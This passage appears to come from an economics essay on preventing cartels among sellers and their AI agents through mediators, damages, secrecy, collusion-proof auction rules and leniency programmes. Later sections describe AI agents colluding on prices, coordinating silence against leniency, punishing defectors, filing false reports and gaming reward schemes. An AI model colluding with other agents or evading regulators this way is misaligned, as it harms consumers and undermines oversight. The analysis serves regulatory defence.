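| Veto over anything worse for them than LL | not available | 3 | 2 |
| Damages | 2.65 | 3 | 2 |

A profit share alone does not change the sellers' choice. It reduces their earnings by the same proportion in every outcome, so HH remains the best outcome for them. It also cannot compensate the consumers, because even if they received all the profit, they would have 12 under the cartel and 14 under competition.

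The veto passes the test because it blocks HH, which gives consumers 4, and allows JJ, which gives them 11, compared with 10 at LL. But it depends on the right baseline. If a cartel is already running and current prices are the baseline, a plan that gives consumers 5 counts as an improvement over 4. The baseline has to be an estimate of what competition would have produced, which nobody can observe while the cartel lasts.

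A veto is also less useful if each consumer holds only a small part of it. *Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies a case where consumers can refuse to let one firm pass on their data to another. For example, firms A and B are at the left and right ends of a mile-long street, with consumers spread evenly between them. Travel costs consumers 64 per mile. B knows where everyone lives and can quote personal prices, while A must charge everyone the same. Without data sharing, A charges 32, sells to the nearest quarter of the street and earns 8, and B earns 36.

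The firms profit most from a deal in which B gives A the data on the half of the street nearer to A. A can then quote personal prices to that half, charging its closest customers up to 64. A's general price now applies only to people nearer B, whom A could not win at any price above zero. A no longer has a reason to keep that price low, so B can charge those people more.

A smaller deal would help both firms and the consumers whose data is shared, without changing anyone else's price. Suppose B shares data only on consumers between a quarter and three-eighths of a mile from A. They switch to A and are better off once travel is counted, by 1 in total. A gains 3 and B loses 1, so any payment from A to B between 1 and 3 leaves both firms ahead.

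Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that an opt-in rule can lead firms to a deal of this kind. If the quarter of consumers nearest A withhold their data, A keeps its general price attractive to them, and the firms' most profitable remaining deal harms no consumer. But *Selling Data to a Competitor (Extended Abstract)* (2023) describes another equilibrium in which everyone in A's half opts in and the firms choose the harmful deal. A single consumer who withdraws gets no better price, because the firms go ahead without that person.

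Each consumer in this model has a veto over their own data but not over the deal. Shoppers facing the two sellers are in a similar position, since one customer's refusal to buy will not end a cartel. The veto in the table works because a single body holds it for all of them.

### Damages

The cartel costs consumers 6 per round compared with competition. If the sellers split the damages equally, each owes 3. Let m be the multiple of damages that courts award and p the probability that the sellers have to pay. A seller then expects to earn 4 − 3pm at HH. This is less than the 3 from joint delivery if pm is above 1/3, and less than the 2 from competition if pm is above 2/3. Between those values, the sellers choose joint delivery if it is available and otherwise still run the cartel.

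*Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) cites an estimate that an American price-fixing cartel has about a 15% chance of being indicted in a given year. US law triples damages, so pm would be 0.45 if every indictment led to payment. But single damages are not unusual in out-of-court settlements, and they would lower pm to 0.15, making HH the most profitable choice again.

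In repeated play without damages, the cartel (HH) and joint delivery (JJ) both require a discount factor of at least 1/3. If a seller that undercuts the cartel owes nothing for that round, damages raise the minimum for HH to 1/3 + pm but don't change it for JJ. With pm at 0.45, sellers whose discount factor is between 1/3 and 0.78 can sustain joint delivery but not the cartel.

However, *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) finds that antitrust law may make a cartel easier to hold together and so allow higher prices. One possible reason is that a sudden price cut attracts attention, so a seller that undercuts the others risks exposing the whole cartel, including itself.

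Expected damages make selfish sellers rank the outcomes in the same order as the objective that penalises only harm. The sellers together expect 8 − 6pm at HH, 6 at JJ and 4 at LL. Adding 10pm to each figure leaves their order unchanged and gives 8 + 4pm, 6 + 10pm and 4 + 10pm, which are the scores under that objective with w equal to pm. In effect, the law sets the weight whether or not the owners want it.

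### Why fixed fines work differently

A fixed fine can deter sellers from forming a cartel, but in Harrington's 2005 model it does not affect the price an existing cartel eventually settles on. The cartel sets a price in each period and risks detection. Sharp price changes make buyers suspicious, so the risk is lowest when the price does not change. A detected cartel pays the fine and its accumulated damages, although the evidence for older damages fades. The cartel raises its price gradually to avoid attention, until it reaches a steady level.

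At that level, a slightly higher price hardly changes the risk of detection, and the fine is the same whatever the price. The expected fine therefore has no bearing on whether to charge a little more. Damages do, because they grow with the overcharge, the difference between the cartel's price and the competitive one. The steady price P* satisfies

π′(P\*) = κ x′(P\*), where κ = δφm / (1 − δβ(1 − φ)).

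Here π is a firm's profit per period and x the damages it incurs per period before the multiple m is applied. The risk of detection at a steady price is φ, the share of past damages that remains provable from one period to the next is β, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and the right side is the extra damages the firm expects to pay. If fines are the only penalty, m is zero and the cartel eventually charges the monopoly price, though higher fines may still change how fast it reaches that price.

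The factor κ replaces pm when past damages stay provable. If φ is 0.15, β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, κ is about 0.35 with single damages and 1.04 with triple damages. For the two sellers, single damages would be just enough to make joint delivery better than the cartel, and triple damages would make the cartel worse than competition.

The method of calculating damages also affects the cartel's price. American courts multiply the overcharge by the number of units sold at the cartel's price. Suppose that buyers demand 1,000 − P units at price P and production costs nothing, so that the monopoly price is 500. With κ at 0.3 and a competitive benchmark of 200, Harrington's formula gives a cartel price of 457. If the court adopts a stricter benchmark of 100, the cartel price rises to 479, because the cartel owes more on each unit and so chooses to sell fewer.

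Damages based on the consumers' whole loss, as in the two-seller example, also cover the purchases buyers gave up. They would lower the price to 412 under either benchmark.

The result on fines holds exactly only if detection depends on price changes alone. Harrington expects fines to regain some influence if high prices also arouse suspicion, but argues that price levels cannot be the main trigger. If they were, a new cartel would raise its price at once and then lower it, whereas the cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised prices over many periods.

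Paying the damages to buyers creates a further problem. Harrington describes earlier models in which buyers know about the cartel and buy more because they hope to collect damages later. In these models, antitrust law has no effect on welfare if the chance of winning in court hardly depends on the price.

### Bargaining with the consumers

The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain without cost will agree on the arrangement with the largest total value, whoever holds the legal rights. The two sellers and their customers would then agree on joint delivery, worth 17, and the rights would determine who pays.

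If the law guarantees competition, bargaining starts from LL and consumers end up with at least 10. If the law allows cartels, bargaining starts from HH. Consumers must then pay the sellers at least 2 to make up for their lost profit, which leaves them with 9 at most. Sellers would also have a reason to threaten a cartel just to be paid for dropping it.

Coase's argument holds only if bargaining is cheap. With a million consumers, each would gain only a tiny part of the 7 from replacing HH with JJ, and each would rather let others pay. If talks that start from LL cost more than the 3 that joint delivery adds, nobody will hold them.

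AI agents might make such talks cheaper. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that agents acting for creators and users negotiate credit, payment and access to copyrighted works. Jurcys and Fenwick count about 280 licensing deals between right holders and AI companies by April 2026. One, with News Corp, is reportedly worth more than \$250 million, but an individual writer has no comparable way to bargain.

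Jurcys and Fenwick expect agents to reduce the cost of reaching a deal, but also to miscoordinate, come into conflict and collude. They therefore want legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight around the negotiations. An agent that bargains for consumers makes them insiders, but it could then join the sellers' agents in a deal that harms someone still outside, such as the courier firm that loses business to joint delivery.

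### Outsiders with opposed interests

Protecting one outsider can hurt another. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent's shortest route crosses somebody's garden. The agent walks around the garden if it places a small weight on the gardener's welfare, but with a weight of 10 it builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well.

In markets, the conflict may be between consumers and a rival firm. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) considers two small retailers who could pool customer data through a mediator. Each consumer wants one particular product, and a retailer makes a sale worth 1 by offering it. If several retailers offer it, the consumer picks one at random.

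Each small retailer has only half the information it needs to identify the right product. Suppose that, out of 100 consumers, both retailers guess correctly for 55, only one does for 40, and neither does for 5. These numbers fit the conditions of the paper's example.

If there are no other sellers, each retailer earns 47.5 and five consumers buy nothing. The mediator can share data about only those five, which raises each retailer's profit to 50. The five consumers get what they want, and no one is worse off.

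The model can also include a dominant firm that already knows what every consumer wants. Without sharing, the two small retailers earn about 28.3 each and the dominant firm earns 43.3. If the mediator shares all the data, all three earn 33.3. The retailers' combined gain of 10 comes entirely from the dominant firm. Consumers gain nothing in this model, because prices are fixed and the dominant firm was already offering each of them the right product.

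If everyone affected had a veto, the dominant firm could block the sharing. The sharing would be allowed if only consumers had a veto, or if the objective gave the dominant firm's losses a weight below 1. There is a good case for leaving these losses out, since a firm loses business whenever its rivals learn to serve customers better. But holding prices fixed hides a possible harm to consumers. *Selling Data to a Competitor* lets firms adjust their prices and finds that the most profitable data deal for them harms consumers. A regulator would have to know which of the two cases it faced.

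If a firm's objective leaves out rivals altogether, the firm may be able to exclude them. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that an incumbent monopolist can keep a newcomer out by committing to give weight to consumer surplus, provided that the cost of entry is neither very low nor very high. The newcomer expects the incumbent to produce so much that entry would be unprofitable. Even consumers may lose in the long run, because when all firms make such commitments, profits fall and some firms may leave the market. In one of the paper's examples, this raises total welfare but lowers consumer surplus, although every remaining firm gives weight to it.

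## Theory: hiding rivals' actions and adding randomness

Without a mediator or a contract, the two sellers can sustain a cartel only if each finds out when the other undercuts it. A regulator could therefore make each seller's actions harder for the other to see, without changing their objectives or payoffs. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes that regulators do this with pricing algorithms by lowering the quality of the data the algorithms use, to hinder collusion before prices rise.

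### Secret price cuts

The reasoning goes back to Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). A cartel member that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that keeps to the agreement, so the cartel has to detect cuts. If it detects them slowly or misses many, it must keep its price close to the competitive level, where members gain little by cheating.

Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount. If a seller gives discounts to 100 customers, the chance that rivals hear about at least one is 63%, and with 1,000 customers it is almost 100%. A seller can hide discounts to a few large customers but not to many small ones, so Stigler expected cartels to work better against small buyers. He also expected them to work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, and badly where the large buyers keep changing, as in construction.

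Rivals often have to infer a price cut from the customers they lose. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers serve 100 customers, each of whom has a 90% chance of staying with the same supplier. A secret price-cutter could take a few customers from each rival and raise its sales by about 50% without arousing suspicion. If the nine rivals pool their figures, it could raise its sales by only about 29% before they suspected it.

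### Price wars without cheating

A cartel can survive even when its members have poor information. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with demand. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then produce at their one-shot equilibrium level for a fixed time, and then restrict output again.

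A price war can be part of a working cartel. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. They fight the price war anyway, because each of them would gain by overproducing if low prices went unpunished.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, based roughly on estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. A price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is a fifth of the time. If the two sellers spent a fifth of their rounds at LL, consumers would get 5.2 on average under the cartel instead of 4, still far below the 10 they get under competition. The same interruptions would lower the joint delivery total from 17 to 16.4.

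### How long cheating has to stay hidden

Let c be a seller's payoff from cooperating, b its payoff from cheating, and q its payoff once punishment starts. Suppose the sellers punish cheating by playing L forever but take T rounds to notice it. Cooperating earns c/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating earns b for T rounds and q in every later round, for a total of b(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) + qδᵀ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

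δᵀ ≥ (b − c) / (b − q).

The right side is (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) for the cartel and (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 2) for joint delivery, and both equal 1/3. If T is 1, this is the threshold for ordinary repeated play. If δ is 0.9, both arrangements hold with a delay of ten rounds but fail with eleven, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31.

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive a condition of the same form for firms that set their prices for T periods at a time. In their market, a firm that undercuts doubles its profit and a price war eliminates profit, so the bound is 1/2.

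They also simplify Green and Porter's model. Demand vanishes in any given period with probability μ, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether a rival undercut it. For the two sellers, the condition under permanent punishment becomes δ(1 − μ) ≥ 1/3, if these shocks hide both kinds of cheating equally well. If δ is 0.9, both arrangements break down when μ exceeds 0.63.

The cartel and joint delivery respond alike because, for the sellers, they are the same game in different units:

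| A seller's payoff | High price or L | Joint delivery or L |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| It cheats alone | 5 | 3.5 |
| Its rival cheats alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both play L | 2 | 2 |

If we subtract 2 from every payoff and then halve those in the cartel's column, both columns become 1, 1.5, −1 and 0. Secrecy that hides both kinds of cheating equally therefore can't break up one arrangement without breaking up the other.

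The exact match comes from the numbers chosen for the example. If the payoff from cheating on joint delivery were 3.8, its bound would be 0.44, and a delay of eight rounds would end joint delivery but not the cartel. If the payoff were 3.25, the bound would be 0.2, and delays of 11 to 15 rounds would end only the cartel. In each case the formula contains only the sellers' payoffs, so consumers' gains and losses don't affect which arrangement breaks first. Secrecy alone therefore can't be relied on to end the cartel and preserve joint delivery.

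A regulator could try to hide prices and leave deliveries visible. Joint delivery would survive, because each seller would see at once whether the other had carried its parcels. A cartel that took 11 rounds to notice a price cut would not survive. This passes the test, but only because the regulator already knows which conduct to hide.

Hiding prices is also hard. Sellers have to tell customers about a low price, and Stigler remarked that nobody had found a way to tell many customers without any rival hearing of it. A seller can also look at its own profit, which drops from 4 to 0 if its rival undercuts the cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that in a market without demand shocks, firms could detect any cut from their own sales. Hiding prices therefore helps only where demand is so unpredictable that a seller can't tell a rival's price cut from a drop in demand.

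### Changing partners at random

A platform that matches agents in pairs could instead keep changing the pairs. Suppose a seller meets the same partner in the next round with probability r, and otherwise meets a stranger who knows nothing of its past. Punishment for cheating lasts only as long as the pair does, so the seller discounts future punishment by δr per round instead of δ. Cooperation then requires c/(1 − δr) ≥ b + qδr/(1 − δr), which simplifies to δr ≥ (b − c)/(b − q).

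The right side is again 1/3 for both arrangements. When δ is 0.9, either arrangement can be sustained only if partners stay together with a probability of at least 0.37. Re-pairing has the same defect as secrecy, since it breaks up joint delivery as readily as it breaks up the cartel.

It may also fail to break up either. The formula assumes that a cheated seller punishes only the partner that cheated it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a group can sustain cooperation even if its members know only their own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out a strategy in which a player cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects against everyone. Defection spreads through the group and eventually reaches the player that started it.

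Suppose four sellers with the payoffs above are paired at random in each round without knowing whom they face. If one cheats on the cartel, the rival it faces immediately starts defecting too, and the defection soon spreads to the other two. Working through the possible pairings gives a threshold for δ of about 0.54. Sellers with a δ of 0.9 could easily sustain the cartel this way, and joint delivery has the same threshold.

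Contagion has weaknesses in larger groups. A player that has just seen a defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because defecting would make defection spread faster. Kandori's result rules this out by requiring a large loss from being cheated, and Pei calls the required loss implausible in very large groups. One mistake can also end cooperation for everyone.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) uses randomness to support cooperation. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, which sometimes triggers an amnesty that returns the whole group to cooperation. For any Prisoner's Dilemma and any group size, players can then sustain cooperation if they are patient enough, even if they make small, independent mistakes. Cooperation is less secure if some players always defect, because the others may see no point in cooperating after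 an amnesty. A regulator could add such players to disrupt collusion, but they would disrupt joint delivery too.

### Cartels that choose secrecy

Some cartels have hidden information from their own members. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) describes how the firms in a graphite cartel passed round a calculator and secretly entered their sales, so that each firm learned only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene reported their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates.

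Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation applies to cartels that divide the market, with each firm selling at home and staying out of its rivals' markets. A firm can price well at home without knowing the state of demand elsewhere, but knowing it would help the firm pick the best moment to enter a rival's market. Less information therefore makes the agreement easier to keep, as long as each firm can still tell when another has entered its own market. They also identify markets where full transparency is best for the cartel, including standard models of price and quantity competition with linear demand. A regulator would therefore need to know which kind of market it faced before hiding data.

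Randomness can also help a cartel. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, study a bidding ring in the Japanese town of Kumatori. They show that the firm chosen to win can do better by randomising its bid and keeping it secret from the other members. A member that breaks the agreement by trying to undercut that bid may then still lose the auction.

*Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) models bidding rings in which an intermediary recommends bids and penalises firms that disobey. The ring's maximum profit rises when the auctioneer discloses more about the bids submitted. A buyer may therefore weaken a ring by publishing less, even though the ring has its own reasons for secrecy.

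### Secrecy combined with a mediator

If secrecy breaks both arrangements, the regulator can try to restore joint delivery through its mediator. If price cuts stay hidden for 11 rounds, sellers with a δ of 0.9 can no longer leave the mediator and sustain the cartel through repeated play. Joint delivery survives because delegating to the mediator benefits each seller even if neither can watch the other. In theory, combining secrecy with the mediator allows JJ and blocks HH.

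The mediator also reduces the secrecy needed. If the sellers return to joint delivery when their cartel collapses, a cheater's later profit is 3 per round instead of 2. The bound for the cartel rises from 1/3 to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 1/2, and a delay of seven rounds is enough to break the cartel. The sellers could still threaten to play L forever, but the threat is fragile because neither would lose anything by delegating instead.

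This approach is again vulnerable to a rival mediator. The trade association's mediator plays H for both sellers, so it works even if neither can see what the other does. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an intermediary that observes demand or costs and tells competing firms only what maximises their collusive profit. The firms do best when the intermediary withholds part of what it knows. A cartel can therefore survive limits on what sellers learn about each other if someone they trust sees everything.

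The combination therefore works only if the regulator can exclude other mediators and its own mediator keeps the information it collects secret. If the mediator published each seller's prices or sales, the sellers could monitor one another again.

### Information that learning creates

Algorithms can also learn about each other without exchanging data. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that regulators should not ban all information exchange among learning algorithms, because the algorithms cannot learn well without some of it.

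Their standard for learning well is *no swap regret*, which means that, in hindsight, an algorithm could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another. They count information as valuable if it lets an algorithm earn more than the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. To do so, the algorithm must have matched its choices to what the other side was doing.

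A simplified version of their proof gives an algorithm three actions, which pay 1/2, −1 and 0 in one state and −1, 1 and 0 in another. The first state lasts 50 rounds, then the second lasts 50. The algorithm has to play the first action throughout the first half, since the state might never change, and earns 25. After the change it can keep playing that action for at most 25 rounds. Beyond that, it would have earned more by playing the third action whenever it played the first. In the remaining rounds it has to play the second action, which now pays 1. It finishes with at least 25, while no single action would have earned more than 0 over all 100 rounds, so it has profited from information without being sent a message.

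In the full proof, Hartline and colleagues replace the changing state with another algorithm that adjusts its behaviour gradually, as many standard learning methods do. They prove that for any algorithm with no swap regret against such an opponent, there are games in which play never settles into an equilibrium where information has no value.

They conclude that rules meant to suppress every implicit channel between algorithms could also rule out algorithms that find competitive prices. They criticise recent laws in California and New York and a bill in Congress on these grounds. They would prefer regulators to test an algorithm's record statistically, offer a safe harbour to algorithms that pass, and examine more closely shared vendors and data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information.

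The theorem is a good argument against a blanket ban but is barely relevant to narrower limits. It shows that such games exist, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case may not be representative. Its algorithms also observe only their own payoffs, so it gives no reason to let sellers share private sales figures.

Information of this kind has no value between the two sellers, because L is the best choice whatever the rival does. An algorithm with no swap regret would end up playing L almost always, since replacing H or J with L always earns more. A regulator that required this property would prevent an unmediated cartel without hiding anything, but it would also prevent unmediated joint delivery. If the test accounts for how a mediator would have responded, an algorithm passes by delegating to either the regulator's mediator or the trade association's, because delegating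 to either earns more than playing L.

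## Theory: rules that survive side deals among the participants

A rule that costs sellers profit gives them a reason to undo it by private agreement. A rule is *collusion-proof* if such agreements leave its designer no worse off. Much of the theory concerns a buyer who runs an auction. The buyer is outside any deal among the bidders but writes the rules they bid under.

### A rule that makes bid-rigging harmless

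Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, give an example with two suppliers competing for a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only that supplier knows it. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and is paid the higher bid. Each supplier does best to bid its true cost, and the buyer pays 2/3 on average, which is the best any rule can do for the buyer when the suppliers don't collude.

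The suppliers can rig this auction. Each first offers the other a payment not to compete. The supplier with the higher offer pays it, and the other then bids 1, so the buyer has to pay 1.

Che and Kim propose a different rule. The buyer always pays 2/3 to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder its bid to do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost c bids 1/2 + c/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the rules compare as follows:

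| Rule | Buyer pays | Supplier with cost 0.3 earns | Supplier with cost 0.6 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second-price auction with a side deal | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Fixed payment of 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Under the fixed payment, the suppliers' joint profit is 2/3 minus the cost of whoever does the job. The cheaper supplier already does it, so no side deal can raise the total. The buyer would pay 2/3 even if they colluded, so the rule protects the buyer without anyone having to detect or forbid collusion.

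A regulator could treat the two sellers and their customers in the same way. It could guarantee consumers a surplus of 11 and make the sellers pay any shortfall:

| Outcome | Sellers' joint profit | Paid to consumers | Sellers keep | Consumers end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| JJ | 6 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| HH | 8 | 7 | 1 | 11 |

As a group, the sellers now prefer joint delivery (JJ) most and the cartel (HH) least. They may still need a private contract to stop each other from returning to L, but that contract would not harm consumers. The payments work like damages that are certain and cover the whole loss, so the regulator must still estimate consumer surplus.

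### What the fixed payment requires

Che and Kim assume that suppliers decide separately whether to take part and collude only afterwards. If they can agree beforehand, they may both refuse the buyer's 2/3 whenever both their costs are higher, which happens one time in nine. The two sellers have a stronger reason to refuse, because by rejecting the regulator's guarantee together they could run the cartel and keep 8 instead of 6. The guarantee therefore has to be compulsory. Mookherjee et al. (2020) model this kind of coordination over participation between an expert and the agent it assesses, such as a rating agency and a borrower.

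The suppliers must also be willing to bear risk. If their costs are 0.8 and 0.9, the higher bidder receives 0.67, pays out 0.77 and loses 0.10. It breaks even or better on average, but an agent with a strict spending limit might not be able to take part.

Finally, the buyer has to know how costs are distributed, because the figure of 2/3 is derived from that distribution. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies a buyer who wants several units and does not know the suppliers' costs. It considers rules under which each supplier does best by being honest, whatever the others do. If suppliers can trade money and units among themselves, the only such rule that survives collusion is a fixed price per unit. If they can trade neither, more complex rules also survive, but these are inefficient and may leave the buyer with nothing.

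### Side deals between agents with secrets

Che and Kim build on the model of side deals in Laffont and Martimort's *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997). The designer announces the rules and each agent decides whether to take part. A third party then offers the agents a side contract that sets what they will report to the designer and pay one another. The third party wants to maximise the agents' total payoff but doesn't know their private information. If any agent refuses the contract, they all act separately under the designer's rules.

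The model assumes that the side contract binds, even though no court would enforce it. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, calls this a shortcut and expects a full account to rest on reputation over time. The assumption deliberately favors the colluders, so a rule that survives a binding side contract should also survive a looser one. AI agents could make the assumption more realistic, because sellers that hand their decisions to the trade association's mediator have a third party that carries out the deal for them.

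Agents may lie to the third party as well as to the designer. A supplier with a low cost can pretend to have a high one, and it will be honest only if honesty pays at least as much. Economists call the extra payment needed to keep it honest an *information rent*. The designer has to pay these rents, and so does anyone who organises a side deal.

This explains why Che and Kim's approach works even when the agents would like to change the outcome the designer wants. Suppose the designer's preferred outcome is worth 10 in total and requires rents of 3, which leaves the designer 7. Another outcome is worth 12 but requires rents of 6, which would leave the designer 6. Che and Kim's rule makes the agents hand over 7 whatever they do. If they switch to the outcome worth 12, they have only 5 left to share but need 6 to keep one another honest, so the side deal fails. Che and Kim prove that when agents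 are risk-neutral and their secrets are statistically independent, the designer can get any payoff that would be possible without collusion.

A side deal among only some bidders can also hurt the others. For example, local construction firms that know one another may collude against firms from elsewhere. If the designer can identify two firms that would belong to any such group, Che and Kim's rule makes those two bear the risk in what the buyer pays everyone else. It sets the remaining firms' terms so that taking part and bidding honestly stay worthwhile whatever the group does. This protects rivals inside the auction, but not firms that the group has kept out of it.

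### When agents know about one another

Preventing collusion becomes costly when one agent's information reveals something about another's. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies a government that decides how much of a public good to provide for two agents. Each agent places either a high or a low value on the good, and when one agent's value is high, the other's is more likely to be high too.

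Without collusion, the government can use each agent's report to check the other's. If one agent reports a low value and the other a high one, the first pays a heavy tax. Even a slight correlation between their values lets the government provide the ideal amount and leave the agents no rent, although the taxes and rewards become enormous as the correlation weakens.

Agents that coordinate their reports can avoid the taxes, so the government provides less of the good and has to leave some rent to those who value it highly. The cost of preventing collusion disappears as the correlation falls to zero.

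In Laffont and Martimort's model, when the agents' values are almost perfectly correlated, the result depends on whether the colluders can verify each other's values. If they can't, the government can cancel the project whenever the reports differ. Honest agents' reports rarely differ, but this rule is enough to break up the side deal, and welfare comes close to the ideal. If the colluders can verify each other's values, the government has to ignore part of what they report, and it provides the same amount when the reports differ as when both are low.

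AI agents may often present this harder case. People who collude usually have to take one another's word about their costs, but two agents could open their logs to each other or give a shared tool access to both owners' accounts. That would remove the obstacle to collusion that keeps collusion-proof rules inexpensive.

Che and Kim find that a designer with at least three agents can generally still get the full payoff when the agents' information is correlated, at least if the side deal includes all of them. Their method fails with only two agents, as in the sellers' market. They leave open how much payoff the designer would lose by preventing side deals within a smaller group when information is correlated.

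### Groups that leave together

An equilibrium is *strong* if no group of players can make all its members better off by changing strategies together. The sellers' game has no strong equilibrium, because both sellers would gain by moving together from LL to HH.

Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a mediator can provide this stability in many games that lack it. In a *strong mediated equilibrium*, all players delegate and no group gains by leaving together. The trade association's mediator meets this condition, because a seller loses by leaving alone and no outcome gives both sellers more than HH. The regulator's mediator does not, because both sellers would gain by leaving together and charging the high price themselves.

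The condition therefore favours the cartel over joint delivery. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz identify a class of mediators that make fair and efficient outcomes stable against coalitions. If the two sellers are the only players, the fair and efficient outcome is HH.

Strong stability can also hold a larger cartel together. A cartel of ten that can deter any single defector may still lose three members who leave together and undercut the other seven. A strongly stable mediator has a response planned for every breakaway group, so no group gains by leaving.

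However, the condition counts every joint departure, including those that would quickly fall apart. Moreno and Wooders (1996) discuss a narrower test, which counts a group's departure only if no part of the group would then want to abandon the new plan. The regulator's mediator passes this test if the sellers meet only once and have no other mediator, because if they left to charge the high price together, each would gain by undercutting the other. Joint delivery is therefore safe against side deals unless something enforces them.

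### When reporting beats silence

Leniency programmes are meant to break up side deals by rewarding participants who report them. The first participant to report a cartel escapes the penalty, and later ones may get smaller reductions. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

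Suppose the cartel is worth 20 more to each seller than competition, which is 2 per round at a discount factor of 0.9. The authority has one chance to uncover it, with a probability of 15%. If it succeeds, the cartel ends and each seller pays a fine of 60. A report also ends the cartel, but the first seller to report pays nothing. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. A seller's expected payoffs, relative to competition, are:

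| Own choice | Rival stays silent | Rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 8 | −60 |
| Report | 0 | −30 |

Each seller does best by matching the other, so both staying silent and both reporting are equilibria. A seller will report if it thinks its rival is more than 21% likely to report. The programme relies on distrust, so sellers that trust each other to stay silent can ignore it.

Reporting is the best choice whatever the rival does only if pF is greater than (1 − p)V, where p is the probability of detection, F the fine and V the value of continuing the cartel. With the numbers above, p has to exceed 25%, so an investigation that raises it from 15% to 30% would be enough to make reporting the best choice. If the cartel has already collapsed, V is zero and any risk of detection is enough.

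Leniency also depends on sellers being unable to make a binding promise to stay silent. If a side contract requires a seller that reports alone to pay the other more than 30, silence is the best choice whatever the rival does. No court would enforce such a contract, but a program that held deposits from both sellers might.

### Why the race may not start

One owner may run the agents of both sellers. If either agent reports, the owner avoids that agent's fine but has to pay the other's. The owner loses 60 by having one agent report and expects to gain 16 by keeping both silent. Reporting is the better choice only if the probability of detection is above 62.5%. Immunity for all of the owner's agents would bring the threshold back to 25%, but the owner would still have no rival who might report first.

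The threshold can also be 62.5% for agents with separate owners if they run on the same model. Two copies with the same information may well reach the same decision. An agent that expects this compares both reporting (−30) with both staying silent (8), instead of comparing its own immunity with its rival's fine.

A shared log has a similar effect. If each agent can see the other start to report and can respond at once, the one that starts has only an even chance of reporting first. Confidential reporting would restore the advantage of starting first. The log may also reveal who reported, and Idowu and colleagues warn that colluding agents may learn to punish those that defect.

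They also point out that an agent that has learned to keep prices high through trial and error may have no internal representation of collusion, and so nothing to confess. A developer can replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy, which weakens the threat of future penalties. Agents may file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards.

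Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by Banerjee that guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price if others retaliate by cutting theirs. The rule doesn't require a confession. In the sellers' market, the guarantee could top up that seller's profit from 2 to 4. Undercutting the cartel would then earn 5 once and 4 in every later round, which is better than earning 4 every round, however patient the seller is. In theory, every seller rushes to cut first, prices become competitive at once, and the regulator never has to pay the guarantee.

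The rule targets HH without punishing JJ, because prices are already low under joint delivery. But sellers with a side deal could stage a price cut and a retaliation to collect the top-up.

### Keeping the designer honest

All these rules depend on someone running them as announced. Laffont's lecture describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a supervisor sometimes finds proof of what an agent is hiding. The agent can bribe the supervisor to claim that it found nothing. To prevent this, the designer must pay the supervisor, for reporting the proof, at least the largest bribe the agent would offer, minus the cost of arranging it.

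The two sellers jointly earn 2 more per round at HH than at JJ, so they would pay the operator of the regulator's mediator up to 2 per round to play H instead of J. If secrecy and legal risk halve what a bribe is worth to the operator, a reward of 1 per round for playing J is enough. The regulator can also reduce the sellers' gain from HH, for example through damages, or make side deals harder to arrange. Laffont cites work in which splitting supervision between two independent bodies makes side deals harder to arrange.

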